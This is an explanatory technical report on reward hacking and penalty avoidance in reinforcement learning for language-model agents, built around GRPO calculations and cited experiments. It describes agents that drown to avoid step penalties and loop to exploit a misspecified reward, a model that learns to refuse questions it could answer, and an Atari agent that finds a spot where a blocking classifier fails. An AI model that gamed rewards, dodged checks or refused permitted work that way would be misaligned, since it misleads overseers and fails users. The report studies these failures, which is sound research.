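# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning from scratch for language-model agents, and the role of supervised initialisation

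## Reinforcement learning for language-model agents, and what "from scratch" means

Island Navigation is a small grid puzzle in which an agent must reach a goal square without stepping into the surrounding water. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on a text version of the puzzle, and models of up to seven billion parameters learned to walk into the water. Drowning ends the attempt early, which is penalised less than a long walk that never reaches the goal.

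Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task, scores the attempts, and makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often precede it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations of the task. Starting reinforcement learning from such a model is called supervised initialisation, though many papers call it a cold start or a warm start. Whether an agent needs this preparation is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on what the model could already do before reinforcement learning began.

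### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes a reply by drawing tokens one after another from those probabilities. The model becomes an agent when a program connects it to a task environment. The program sends the model an observation as text, and the model replies, usually with some reasoning followed by an action in a fixed format. The program extracts the action, carries it out, and sends back the next observation. It also records a reward, a single number used in training. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) distinguishes free text, which doesn't change the environment, from actions such as move("north"), which change it or fetch information from it.

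In Çağatan and Zhao's version, the model sees the grid drawn in ordinary characters. The prompt gives the agent's identity and the available moves, but not the aim of the puzzle or the rewards, so the model has to discover these by trying.

Extracting the action can fail because, early in training, agents drop the tags that mark an action, double them, or mix stray prose into them. In *T²PO* (2026), a training method for agents, the program applies a strict format check and a lenient one. A reply that passes only the lenient check still produces a move, and one that fails both produces a placeholder instead. The program deducts a fixed amount from the task reward for any reply that fails the strict check, so an agent may lose reward for bad formatting before it has learned anything about the puzzle.

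An episode is one complete attempt, from the first observation to the end, and the return is the sum of all its rewards and penalties. For example, *PIVOT* (2026), a study of agents that see the board as an image, uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent receives 11 for solving the puzzle and loses 0.1 for each step, plus another 0.1 for each invalid action. An episode lasts at most nine steps. With no invalid actions, a solution in five steps gives a return of 11 − 0.5 = 10.5, and nine steps without a solution give −0.9. The success rate is the share of attempts that solve the puzzle, and is measured separately from the return.

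In much reinforcement learning on language models, an episode consists of one reply. The model gets a maths problem, for example, writes an answer and receives a score. In agent-training systems such as *RAGEN* (2025), whose tasks include Sokoban and the grid puzzle Frozen Lake, an episode runs over many replies, and a score given at the end has to serve as feedback on all of them.

### Learning from demonstrations and learning from reward

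The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. For a language model, the policy is its token probabilities, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. SFT and reinforcement learning both change $\theta$, but they differ in where the training text comes from and how much each piece of it counts toward the update.

SFT takes a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ and lowers the loss

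$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

This is the objective given in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), with the sign reversed so that lower is better. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to each token of the demonstration, given the tokens before it. The formula contains no reward and gives bad moves in a demonstration as much weight as good ones. Training on it also never exposes the model to the consequences of its own mistakes.

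Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded text with the model's own. The basic form, known as a policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(\tau)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\tau$ is an episode produced by the current model, $a_t$ is a token the model generated, and $s_t$ is all the input and output that preceded that token. The weight $A(\tau)$, called the advantage, measures how much better the episode scored than a comparison value. A positive advantage makes the episode's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as guess-and-check, in which the model generates guesses, a reward function scores them, and the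 model is trained by ordinary next-token prediction with each guess weighted by its reward. A behaviour that never appears among the guesses gets no weight, even if it would have earned a high reward.

The algorithms differ mostly in how they compute the advantage. An older standard, PPO, trains a second network to predict the return and compares each episode with the prediction. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the water-seeking agents. GRPO samples a group of $G$ episodes from the same starting point and scores each against the others:

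$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose four Sokoban attempts in a group return 10.5, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.9. The mean is 1.95 and the standard deviation is about 4.94, so the solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Now suppose that all four attempts failed, and that one returned −0.5 because it ended after five steps, while the others again returned −0.9. The attempt that returned −0.5 also gets an advantage of 1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so the advantage doesn't show whether the best attempt solved the puzzle or just failed in fewer steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to leave out the division, but notes the drawback that groups with a few correct answers among many wrong ones would then count for less, although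 the model could learn something valuable from them.

Most GRPO set-ups also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Shao and colleagues used 0.04, Çağatan and Zhao 0.01, and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, 0.001. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss rather than to the rewards, so it does not enter the advantage. The reference is usually the model from the start of reinforcement learning, though DeepSeek-AI replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps. With a fixed reference, the penalty keeps the agent near its starting behaviour, good or bad, which after SFT is close to the demonstrations.

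### Three meanings of "from scratch"

In the older literature, "from scratch" means starting from random weights. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Island Navigation, trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each rather than language models. Such a network begins by moving more or less at random. Both algorithms tested solved Island Navigation within a million time steps, after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The paper excludes the worst quarter of runs and reports a good deal of tuning, so the result describes training that went well. Still, the result rules out the simplest explanation for the language models' failure in Island Navigation, that an agent without demonstrations is bound to get stuck there, because these networks solved it with no prior knowledge of the task.

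For language models, "from scratch" often means applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only been pretrained. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI skipped SFT and rewarded correct answers and the right format, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company began training the successor, DeepSeek-R1, with thousands of cold-start examples. Its stated reasons were that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, though R1-Zero had learned to solve the problems without such examples.

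In a weaker sense, "from scratch" also applies to instruct models, which have been trained further to follow instructions but have seen no demonstrations of the task. Çağatan and Zhao chose instruct models because smaller pretrained-only models frequently produced invalid actions. Their agents had therefore already been through SFT, though not on grid puzzles, so calling the training "RL without SFT" would be misleading. In this report, reinforcement learning from scratch for language-model agents covers both base and instruct models, provided they have seen no demonstrations of the task. It does not cover training from random weights, which the report refers to by that name.

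Both kinds of pretrained model already have some abilities before reinforcement learning starts. The starting model in *DeepSeek-R1* correctly answered about one competition problem in six. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), the base model establishes the "starting capabilities and behavior distribution" of a run. Two experiments show how much depends on this starting point.

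Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model from random weights, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the copies. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from about 2% to about 18%. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, some runs improved while others that differed only in random seed did not. On harder competition problems the gains were weaker, and adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining helped more than making the model four times larger. Copies that more often got at least one answer right in several tries before reinforcement learning also tended to do better after it.

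Tsilivis and colleagues show the mechanism in a cleaner setting. They pretrained small models to compute the parity of a string of bits. A quarter of the training examples included the working, and the rest gave only the answer. The trained models wrote out the working about a quarter of the time and were right when they did; otherwise they guessed. Their most likely reply was a guess without working, so they looked no better than chance on a standard test. Reinforcement learning brought them to full accuracy almost at once because they already produced some correct, worked answers that it could make more frequent. It could fail, however, if it began too early in pretraining.

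Behavioural priors are a matter of degree, and an agent with "no behavioural prior" is the extreme case. A pretrained model that has never seen a demonstration of Sokoban has probably read about the game, and it can write "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning depends on how often the starting model does the useful thing unaided, in the required format, for long enough to collect the reward. That is easier when the task needs one maths answer than when it needs thirty consecutive moves.

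### Reward hacking, penalty avoidance and failure to learn

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking: optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

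$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In Skalse and colleagues' example, a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. They use "optimising" to mean running a search that tends towards higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches the highest. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that almost no proxy is unhackable under this definition, because it would have to equal the true reward up to scaling. That is a fair objection to using the definition as a safety standard, but the definition works well enough for describing a training run in which measured reward rose while the agent failed at the task the designer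 intended, or got worse at it.

The Boat Race puzzle, also from Leike and colleagues, shows an agent exploiting a misspecified reward, one whose highest-scoring behaviour need not be the intended one. The agent should sail clockwise round a track of eight squares, four of them marked with arrows. Every move loses 1 point, and entering an arrow square in the right direction earns 3. A full lap earns 12 − 8 = 4. Stepping on and off a single arrow square earns 3 − 2 = 1 every two moves, so eight moves also earn 4, with no progress round the track. In Çağatan and Zhao's runs, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models settled on moving back and forth, with a visible return of about 22 and a hidden score for real progress near zero. A much larger model that sailed laps without any training on the puzzle earned about 24 in visible reward and 48 on the hidden score. *Traversing the solution space of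 neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that a small network trained only on the visible reward also finds the exploit, so it does not depend on language models.

In Island Navigation, by contrast, the visible reward is the true one. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 50 and ends the episode, just as drowning does. An agent that learns to drown is showing penalty avoidance, because it has settled on a behaviour whose only advantage is a smaller penalty, although solving the task would earn more. Strictly, the definition from Skalse and colleagues does not cover this case, because a reward cannot be hackable against itself. The definition does cover it if the success rate replaces the true reward, since an agent that wanders and occasionally finds the goal can have a lower average return than one that always drowns, yet solve more puzzles. *AI Finds A Way* (2026)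 describes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking, one from a flawed reward and one from a loosely constrained environment. Penalty avoidance fits neither neatly, because the island's reward ranks success highest and its rules have no bug.

Plain failure to learn also leaves the puzzle unsolved. If every Sokoban attempt runs to the ninth step and returns −0.9, every advantage is zero. Training then has no behaviour to reinforce or discourage, so both the return and the success rate stay flat. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robot training, makes a similar distinction between reward hacking, where perceived success is high and true success is low, and "signal-limited" failure, where both are low. An agent that has learned to drown fits neither category well, because its return is still poor but has improved through learning the wrong behaviour.

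In practice the separation takes two checks. The first is whether the agent is learning at all. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging real task metrics apart from the training reward, and a return that climbs while the success rate does not is enough to exclude plain failure to learn. The second is whether solving the task would earn more reward than the agent's current behaviour. On the island it would earn much more, so an agent that reached the goal by chance often enough would have a strong incentive to change its behaviour. Leike and colleagues make the same point about puzzles of this type in general, and contrast them with faulty rewards, which an agent has no incentive to correct. In Boat Race a perfect lap earns no more than the cheat, so demonstrations can start an agent on the right route, but the reward gives it no incentive to stay there.

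## Why penalties can make giving up the best-paid choice

Reaching the goal on the island earns far more reward than drowning, but an agent that tries to reach it won't always succeed. If most attempts fail, the total penalties may exceed the reward from the occasional success.

### A worked example

In an imaginary puzzle, a solution earns a reward of 50, each move subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. Solving the puzzle takes 10 moves, so the return is 50 − 10 = 40. A failed attempt uses all 50 moves, for a return of −50. The agent can also quit on its first move, for a return of −1.

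If the agent solves the puzzle with probability $p$, its average return from trying is

$$40p - 50(1-p) = 90p - 50.$$

Trying has a higher expected reward than quitting only if $90p - 50 > -1$, where $p$ is the probability of success, so $p$ has to exceed 49/90, or about 54%. An agent that succeeds on 2% of its tries averages −48.2 points per try, and would average 47.2 points more by quitting every time.

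The best possible policy solves the puzzle every time and gets a reward of 40, far more than quitting ever gets, so the reward is not misspecified. But the weak agent does not have that policy, and quitting gets the highest reward of anything it can do now.

The same calculation works for any task with three outcomes. If success returns $S$, failure returns $F$ and quitting returns $Q$, the break-even probability is

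$$p^* = \frac{Q - F}{S - F}.$$

The numerator is how much more quitting returns than failing, and the denominator is the gap between the returns for success and failure. If moves were free, quitting and failing would both return 0, the threshold would be 0, and any chance of success would make trying worthwhile. With the move penalty, a bigger prize lowers the threshold slowly. A prize of 500 instead of 50 lowers it to about 9%, and the prize would have to exceed 2,410 before a 2% chance was worth taking. The Sokoban rewards described earlier penalise failure much less. If that game let the player quit for a penalty of 0.1, the threshold would be 0.8/11.4, or about 7%.

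An agent could also make ten moves and quit on the eleventh if it has not solved the puzzle. The penalty for failing is then 11 instead of 50, and the success rate needed to make trying worthwhile falls to about 20%. With a 2% success rate, the agent still scores higher on average by quitting at once.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a language model able to abandon its reasoning at any token should stop when the expected value of continuing falls below the reward for stopping. They prove that a model following this rule never does worse on average than the same model without the option to stop, provided it knows the expected value exactly. Their proof that no other policy does better needs stronger assumptions, namely that the underlying model is already the best possible one and that there is no KL penalty. The rule therefore makes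 good use of the ability a weak model has, but it doesn't show whether more training would have made the model able to finish.

### How GRPO scores the quitter

Under GRPO, the advantage of quitting depends on how the other attempts in the group went. Suppose the agent quits once and tries three times in a group of four. The last column gives the chance of each case when 2% of tries succeed.

| Solutions in three tries | Returns | Advantage of quitting | Advantage of each solution | Advantage of each failure | Chance at $p$ = 2% |
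|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50, −50, −50, −1 | +1.73 | – | −0.58 | 94.1% |
| 1 | −50, −50, −1, 40 | +0.38 | +1.47 | −0.92 | 5.8% |
| 2 | −50, −1, 40, 40 | −0.22 | +0.88 | −1.55 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 40, 40, 40, −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 | – | under 0.001% |

In the most common case, all three tries fail, and quitting gets a large positive advantage because −1 is the highest return in the group. If one try succeeds, quitting still gets an advantage of about +0.38 because the two failures lower the group's mean return to −15.25. The update then makes both solving and quitting more likely. It discourages quitting only when at least two of the three tries succeed. Averaged over the four cases, the advantage of quitting reaches zero at a success rate of about 52%, close to the 54% calculated from the raw returns.

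As in the earlier Sokoban groups, the size of the gap between returns does not affect the advantage. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one episode in a group of $G$ has a different return from the others, which are all equal, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ or $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is ±1.73 for groups of four. When the other three episodes fail, GRPO therefore reinforces quitting as strongly as solving the task, although quitting scores 49 points more than failing and solving scores 90 more.

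All this assumes that the agent sometimes quits, since GRPO can't reinforce an exit that the agent never takes.

### Ending early

A penalty per step rewards an agent for ending the episode sooner, whether or not it solves the task. For example, agents in Çağatan and Zhao's island environment ended episodes by drowning. If an agent can't end the episode early, it may still be able to avoid penalties by no longer taking the actions that incur them.

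Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. They trained language-model agents on tasks such as system administration and customer service, and warn against penalising an "unproductive step", since the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. When they removed the reward for success and left only penalties, task success fell to zero on every seed. That is an extreme case, because no policy can score higher than doing nothing when success earns no reward. Li and Shi report only the general pattern, as the results varied a lot at larger scales. Their test of a penalty on every step is closer to the puzzle. The penalty made training worse on a four-stage file-handling task that the untrained model completed about 8% of the time, though they consider such a penalty useful for very long tasks.

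Other penalties do not make giving up the highest-reward choice, even for weak agents. Li and Shi trained a four-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which the agent types real shell commands, and penalised destructive commands such as those that delete whole directories. The model completed about one task in ten with or without the penalty. With the penalty, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13.

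This agent may have kept working because it could avoid the penalty by choosing a different command. A harmless failure then scored no worse than stopping, so the threshold in the break-even formula stayed at zero. An agent penalised for every move can't avoid the penalty by switching commands. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, though, because Li and Shi's full method also rewards good actions and supplies a few demonstrations.

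Game-playing programs gave up in similar ways long before language-model agents existed. One program from 2013 learned to play Nintendo games from a short recording of a person playing. It looked for values in the game's memory that tended to rise during the recording, then searched for button presses that would make them rise further. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, cleared no lines, and paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it. It never resumed. In Bubble Bobble, a platform game, it also paused when every continuation looked bad, but its search eventually found a good one, and it resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing was a sensible way to wait for a better move, but it amounted to giving up if the search never found one.

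Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe a reinforcement-learning agent that died on purpose in the Atari game Road Runner. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of level 1, where it scored more than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. This isn't strictly penalty avoidance, because dying brought extra points and not just a smaller loss. But the agent was stuck for a similar reason, because it would score poorly on level 2 until it learned to play it. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to block fatal moves, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new place to die, in the top right corner of the screen, where an early version of the classifier failed to block it.

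### Declining to answer

Developers who want a model to stop guessing often give 1 for a correct answer, take away $\lambda$ for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer is correct with probability $q$, answering is worth

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda,$$

which is positive only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is Chow's threshold, which the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970. It is the break-even formula with $S = 1$, $F = -\lambda$ and $Q = 0$. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 4.5 at about 82%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. In the imaginary puzzle, a solution gains 41 and a failure loses 49 relative to quitting, which is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of about 1.2.

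Abstaining below the threshold is correct if the scores reflect what the designer wants. If a wrong medical answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a model that is 70% confident should hand the question to someone else. Choosing when to abstain can take real skill. Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from a model's internal activity, whether its reasoning would end in a correct answer. The model, Phi-3, solved 16% of the competition mathematics problems in OlympiadBench. When it dropped the 90% of attempts rated least likely to succeed, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

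Abstention goes wrong when the model declines questions where its chance of success is above the threshold. It is also a poor result when training is meant to raise $q$. The agent with a 2% chance at the puzzle is right to quit today, but if it always quits, it produces no solutions to learn from.

In an experiment by Che and colleagues, a model learned to refuse questions it could answer correctly. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, mixing some that it usually got right with enough hard ones that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 held-out questions that it knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, on all three seeds. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. The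 median stayed at 1.000 when they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, so the losses on those questions had taught the model to refuse easy ones too.

Che and colleagues built the mixture to meet the conditions under which their theory predicts collapse. They point to two systems from other developers that used a penalty of 1 and avoided collapse. Both gave fewer false answers without refusing everything, possibly because answering earned a positive reward on average in their training data.

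GRPO can also encourage a model to answer when it should abstain. Once the model answers so rarely that a group of four contains at most one answer, that answer gets +1.73 if right and −1.73 if wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Training then favours answering whenever $q$ is above 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, for example, training encourages answers at 60% confidence, although under Chow's rule the model should abstain below 82%. Che and colleagues conclude that in this regime the penalty has no effect on the confidence above which the model answers.

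### Harmless filler

A penalty for malformed output, such as the fixed deduction in *T²PO*, teaches an agent to write valid moves but not which valid move to make. If the imaginary puzzle also deducted 1 for each invalid move, an agent that wrote "left" fifty times would get a return of −50, while one that produced fifty garbled replies would get −100. An agent could therefore gain 50 points by learning the format without getting any closer to a solution.

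*PGPO* (2026), a training method for agents with many-step tasks, reports that a penalty for invalid actions could not distinguish a failed episode that nearly reached the goal from one that wandered among valid moves. Invalid actions made up 0.33% of all actions in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 1.69% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the last 30 training steps, the rates were 0.04% and 0.13%. Because invalid actions were rare and becoming rarer, filler did no obvious harm on these benchmarks.

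*Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) shows how a format incentive can do harm. A half-billion-parameter model was trained on grade-school maths with a separate reward for giving its answer as an integer. Under one training method, its replies shrank drastically while the integer reward rose sharply, and the model ended up writing little more than digits. Although this setup rewarded good format instead of penalising bad format, the incentive is the same, because a reply without the reward scores lower than one with it.

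Short filler does not always come from a penalty, however. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that was supposed to fix bugs in whole code repositories and ended up producing four tokens per reply. The guide gives two explanations: instability in training on very rare successes, and a retreat to a safe output that "at least didn't make things worse". Instability seems the better explanation, because the reward was binary and a four-token reply scored the same as any other failure.

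### Skipping tools and answering briefly

Calling a search engine or a translator takes time and money, so developers sometimes subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each call. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the penalty is 0.1, a call has to raise accuracy by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) proves that, under GRPO, when no tool improves accuracy enough to outweigh its penalty, answering directly has a positive expected advantage and using a tool has a negative one.

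How much a tool helps an agent depends on the agent's current skill. An agent that writes poor search queries gains little from searching, even if it could learn to gain a lot. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) therefore warns that strong penalties for using tools early in training may lead agents to avoid them altogether before learning when they help.

Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Translate-R1* that a penalty can discourage a model from using even a tool that clearly helps. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a much larger model for translations. When calls carried no penalty, the model translated almost everything, including text it could already read. A flat penalty per call reduced these unnecessary calls but also discouraged useful ones. On question answering in low-resource languages, the model scored 48.7 with the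 flat penalty, against 74.5 when the penalty applied only after the model had shown it could manage without the tool. In high-resource languages, where the model rarely needed translation, the flat penalty did slightly better, 82.0 against 80.7.

Changing the size of the penalty did not help, which is odd if the only problem is that the penalty outweighs the reward gained by using the tool. Jayarao and colleagues blame occasional correct answers without the tool, which make the tool calls in the same group look wasteful. GRPO's normalisation would make this worse. If all four answers in a group are correct and two used the tool, the two without it get +1 and the two with it get −1, however small the penalty.

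Penalties for length can lead to answers that are short and wrong. In an experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model received 1 for a correct maths answer and lost 0.005 for every token. After 50 training steps, its average answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average return implied by those figures still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the token penalty fell by more than the reward for correct answers did. On a harder set of problems, the implied return was negative both before and after training, so an empty reply, which returns 0, would have scored higher.

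Rewarding brevity regardless of correctness also weakens the incentive to answer correctly. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that when even wrong answers earned a reward for being short, a short wrong answer scored about the same as a long correct one. The resulting model was less accurate and more long-winded than one that earned the brevity reward only for correct answers.

The model that lost 18 points of accuracy on GSM8K had already learned to reason through the problems from SFT on worked solutions. The per-token penalty then outweighed the reward gained from much of that reasoning, so the model stopped doing it.

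## How policy-gradient training gets stuck on giving up

The break-even formula treats an agent's skill as fixed, but during training its skill and how often it quits both change. An agent in the imaginary puzzle may learn to quit almost every episode before practice raises its skill above 54%.

### A model with two parameters

Suppose two numbers control the agent. The first, $a$, sets the probability $q$ that it quits on its first move, and the second, $b$, sets the probability $p$ that it solves the puzzle if it tries. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each number into a probability, so $q = \sigma(a)$ and $p = \sigma(b)$. These numbers are called logits, and a language model computes one for every possible next token.

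With the returns from the imaginary puzzle, the expected return is

$$J = q\,V_{\text{quit}} + (1-q)\,V_{\text{try}}, \qquad V_{\text{quit}} = -1, \quad V_{\text{try}} = 90p - 50.$$

Policy-gradient training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on $J$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = q(1-q)\,(V_{\text{quit}} - V_{\text{try}}), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = (1-q)\,p(1-p)\cdot 90.$$

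The factors $q(1-q)$ and $p(1-p)$ come from the slope of the logistic function, which is nearly flat when a probability is close to 0 or 1. The extra $(1-q)$ in the second gradient is the share of episodes in which the agent tries. Both gradients are special cases of a general formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), which multiplies three factors: how often the agent reaches a situation, how often it takes an action there, and the action's advantage.

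| Quitting rate $q$ | Gradient on quitting | Gradient on skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.24 | 1.68 |
| 50% | 11.80 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 2.24 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Skill stays at 2% throughout the table. At a quitting rate of 5%, both logits rise, but the quitting logit rises faster. As the agent quits more often, the gradient on skill shrinks, while the gradient on quitting grows and then shrinks.

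In training, both probabilities move at once. Dividing the rate of change of $q$ by that of $p$ gives an equation with an exact solution, provided that training takes very small steps along the true gradient:

$$\frac{dq}{q^2(1-q)} = \frac{(49 - 90p)\,dp}{90\,p^2(1-p)^2}.$$

The outcome depends heavily on the agent's initial quitting rate and skill. An agent that starts with a quitting rate of 5% and a skill of 2% improves, but by the time its skill reaches 16% it quits 90% of its episodes. Quitting peaks at 98.4%, when skill passes 54%, and then falls. If the quitting rate starts at 1% instead, skill grows faster from the beginning and quitting never rises above 1.4%. If the agent starts with a quitting rate of 5% and a skill of 1%, quitting keeps rising until the agent tries only once in about 40 trillion episodes. In principle the agent recovers in all three cases, but in the last one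 no real training run would be long enough.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse the same kind of trap when an agent chooses among several actions with fixed rewards. Plain policy gradient eventually finds the best action, but it can take exponentially long to abandon a worse one that it already favours. Actions with even lower rewards deepen the trap, because they lower the average reward that the favoured action is compared with. Failed attempts have this effect in the puzzle, since quitting scores well only in comparison with −50. In one simulation, the three actions had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent initially chose the best one 1% of the time. It needed more than 7,000 updates to escape, even though it followed the exact gradient.

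The two-parameter model assumes that skill is a single number that rises smoothly with practice, whereas a language model may have to get dozens of tokens right before it solves anything. It also uses exact averages, whereas a real run with a 2% success rate often goes many episodes without a solution.

The biggest simplification is probably that the two logits move independently, whereas in a neural network the same weights affect both. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when two skills share parameters in *Ray Interference*. In their small simulated problems, the skill that was ahead often suppressed the other, which improved only after a long plateau. They attribute the plateau to reinforcement-learning agents producing their own training data, since "an incompetent agent will not generate much relevant training data". In their formulas, the learning signal for a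 skill at level $u$ is proportional to $u(1-u)$ in reinforcement learning and to $1-u$ in supervised learning. At a skill of 2%, the supervised signal is 50 times larger. The plateaus disappeared when they trained the same small networks on the correct answers.

### Groups in which every episode scores the same

When every episode in a GRPO group quits, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the GRPO update is then exactly zero, which leaves only the KL penalty.

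If the agent quits with probability $q$, it quits in every episode of a group of $G$ with probability $q^G$. With groups of four, this happens in 81% of groups at a quitting rate of 95%, and in 94% at the peak rate of 98.4%. Larger groups help only a little. With eight episodes per group, the shares are 66% and 88%.

Groups in which every attempt fails can be just as common. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, a group of $G$ attempts gives no signal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a success rate of 2% and groups of eight, this probability is 85%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) also gives 85% for the worst point of the training it analyses, and describes the policy there as effectively frozen.

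Such groups are also common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined 16,882 steps of a GRPO run on competition mathematics with groups of eight. In 58.8% of the steps, the rewards in a group were all equal, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. These figures include groups in which all eight answers are right, which become more common as a model improves, so they aren't evidence of giving up. Rewards can also be equal because the starting model's outputs vary little, which *RC-GRPO* (2026) gives as a common reason for GRPO to fail on tool-using agents after heavy SFT.

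*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents GRPO's dependence on mixed results as an advantage, because it concentrates training on problems at the edge of the model's ability. This holds while the model is trying to solve the puzzles. Once it gives up on all of them, easy and hard puzzles return the same −1, so GRPO can no longer identify the problems at that edge.

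One popular remedy is to discard uniform groups and sample new ones until the batch is full. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected progress per episode unchanged, because each update is larger but needs proportionately more episodes. If the agent attempts the task in only one episode in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight are uniform, and the program must generate about 125 groups to find a usable one. That group usually contains a single failed attempt, so the update makes attempts even rarer.

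### When rewards barely vary

Rewards don't have to be identical for learning to stall. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the reward varies little across the model's own outputs. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y$ of length $L$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\cdot \operatorname{STD}_{y}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}.$$

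Here $V$ is the expected reward, STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's outputs, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. Reducing the standard deviation by a factor of 1,000 lowers the upper bound on the gradient by a factor of 100. The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient vanishes as the standard deviation approaches zero, whether the model is doing well or badly.

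The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the model turns logits into probabilities with a softmax, and that each episode is a single reply. It gives only an upper limit on the gradient, so a prompt with varied rewards can still have a small one. Razin and colleagues extend the result to PPO but do not cover GRPO, which came later. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly offsets the effect. Che and colleagues calculate that, with this division, the expected push on a rare action shrinks with the square root of the action's probability. Once a typical group contains at most one example of the action, the push shrinks in direct proportion to the probability, as it would without the division.

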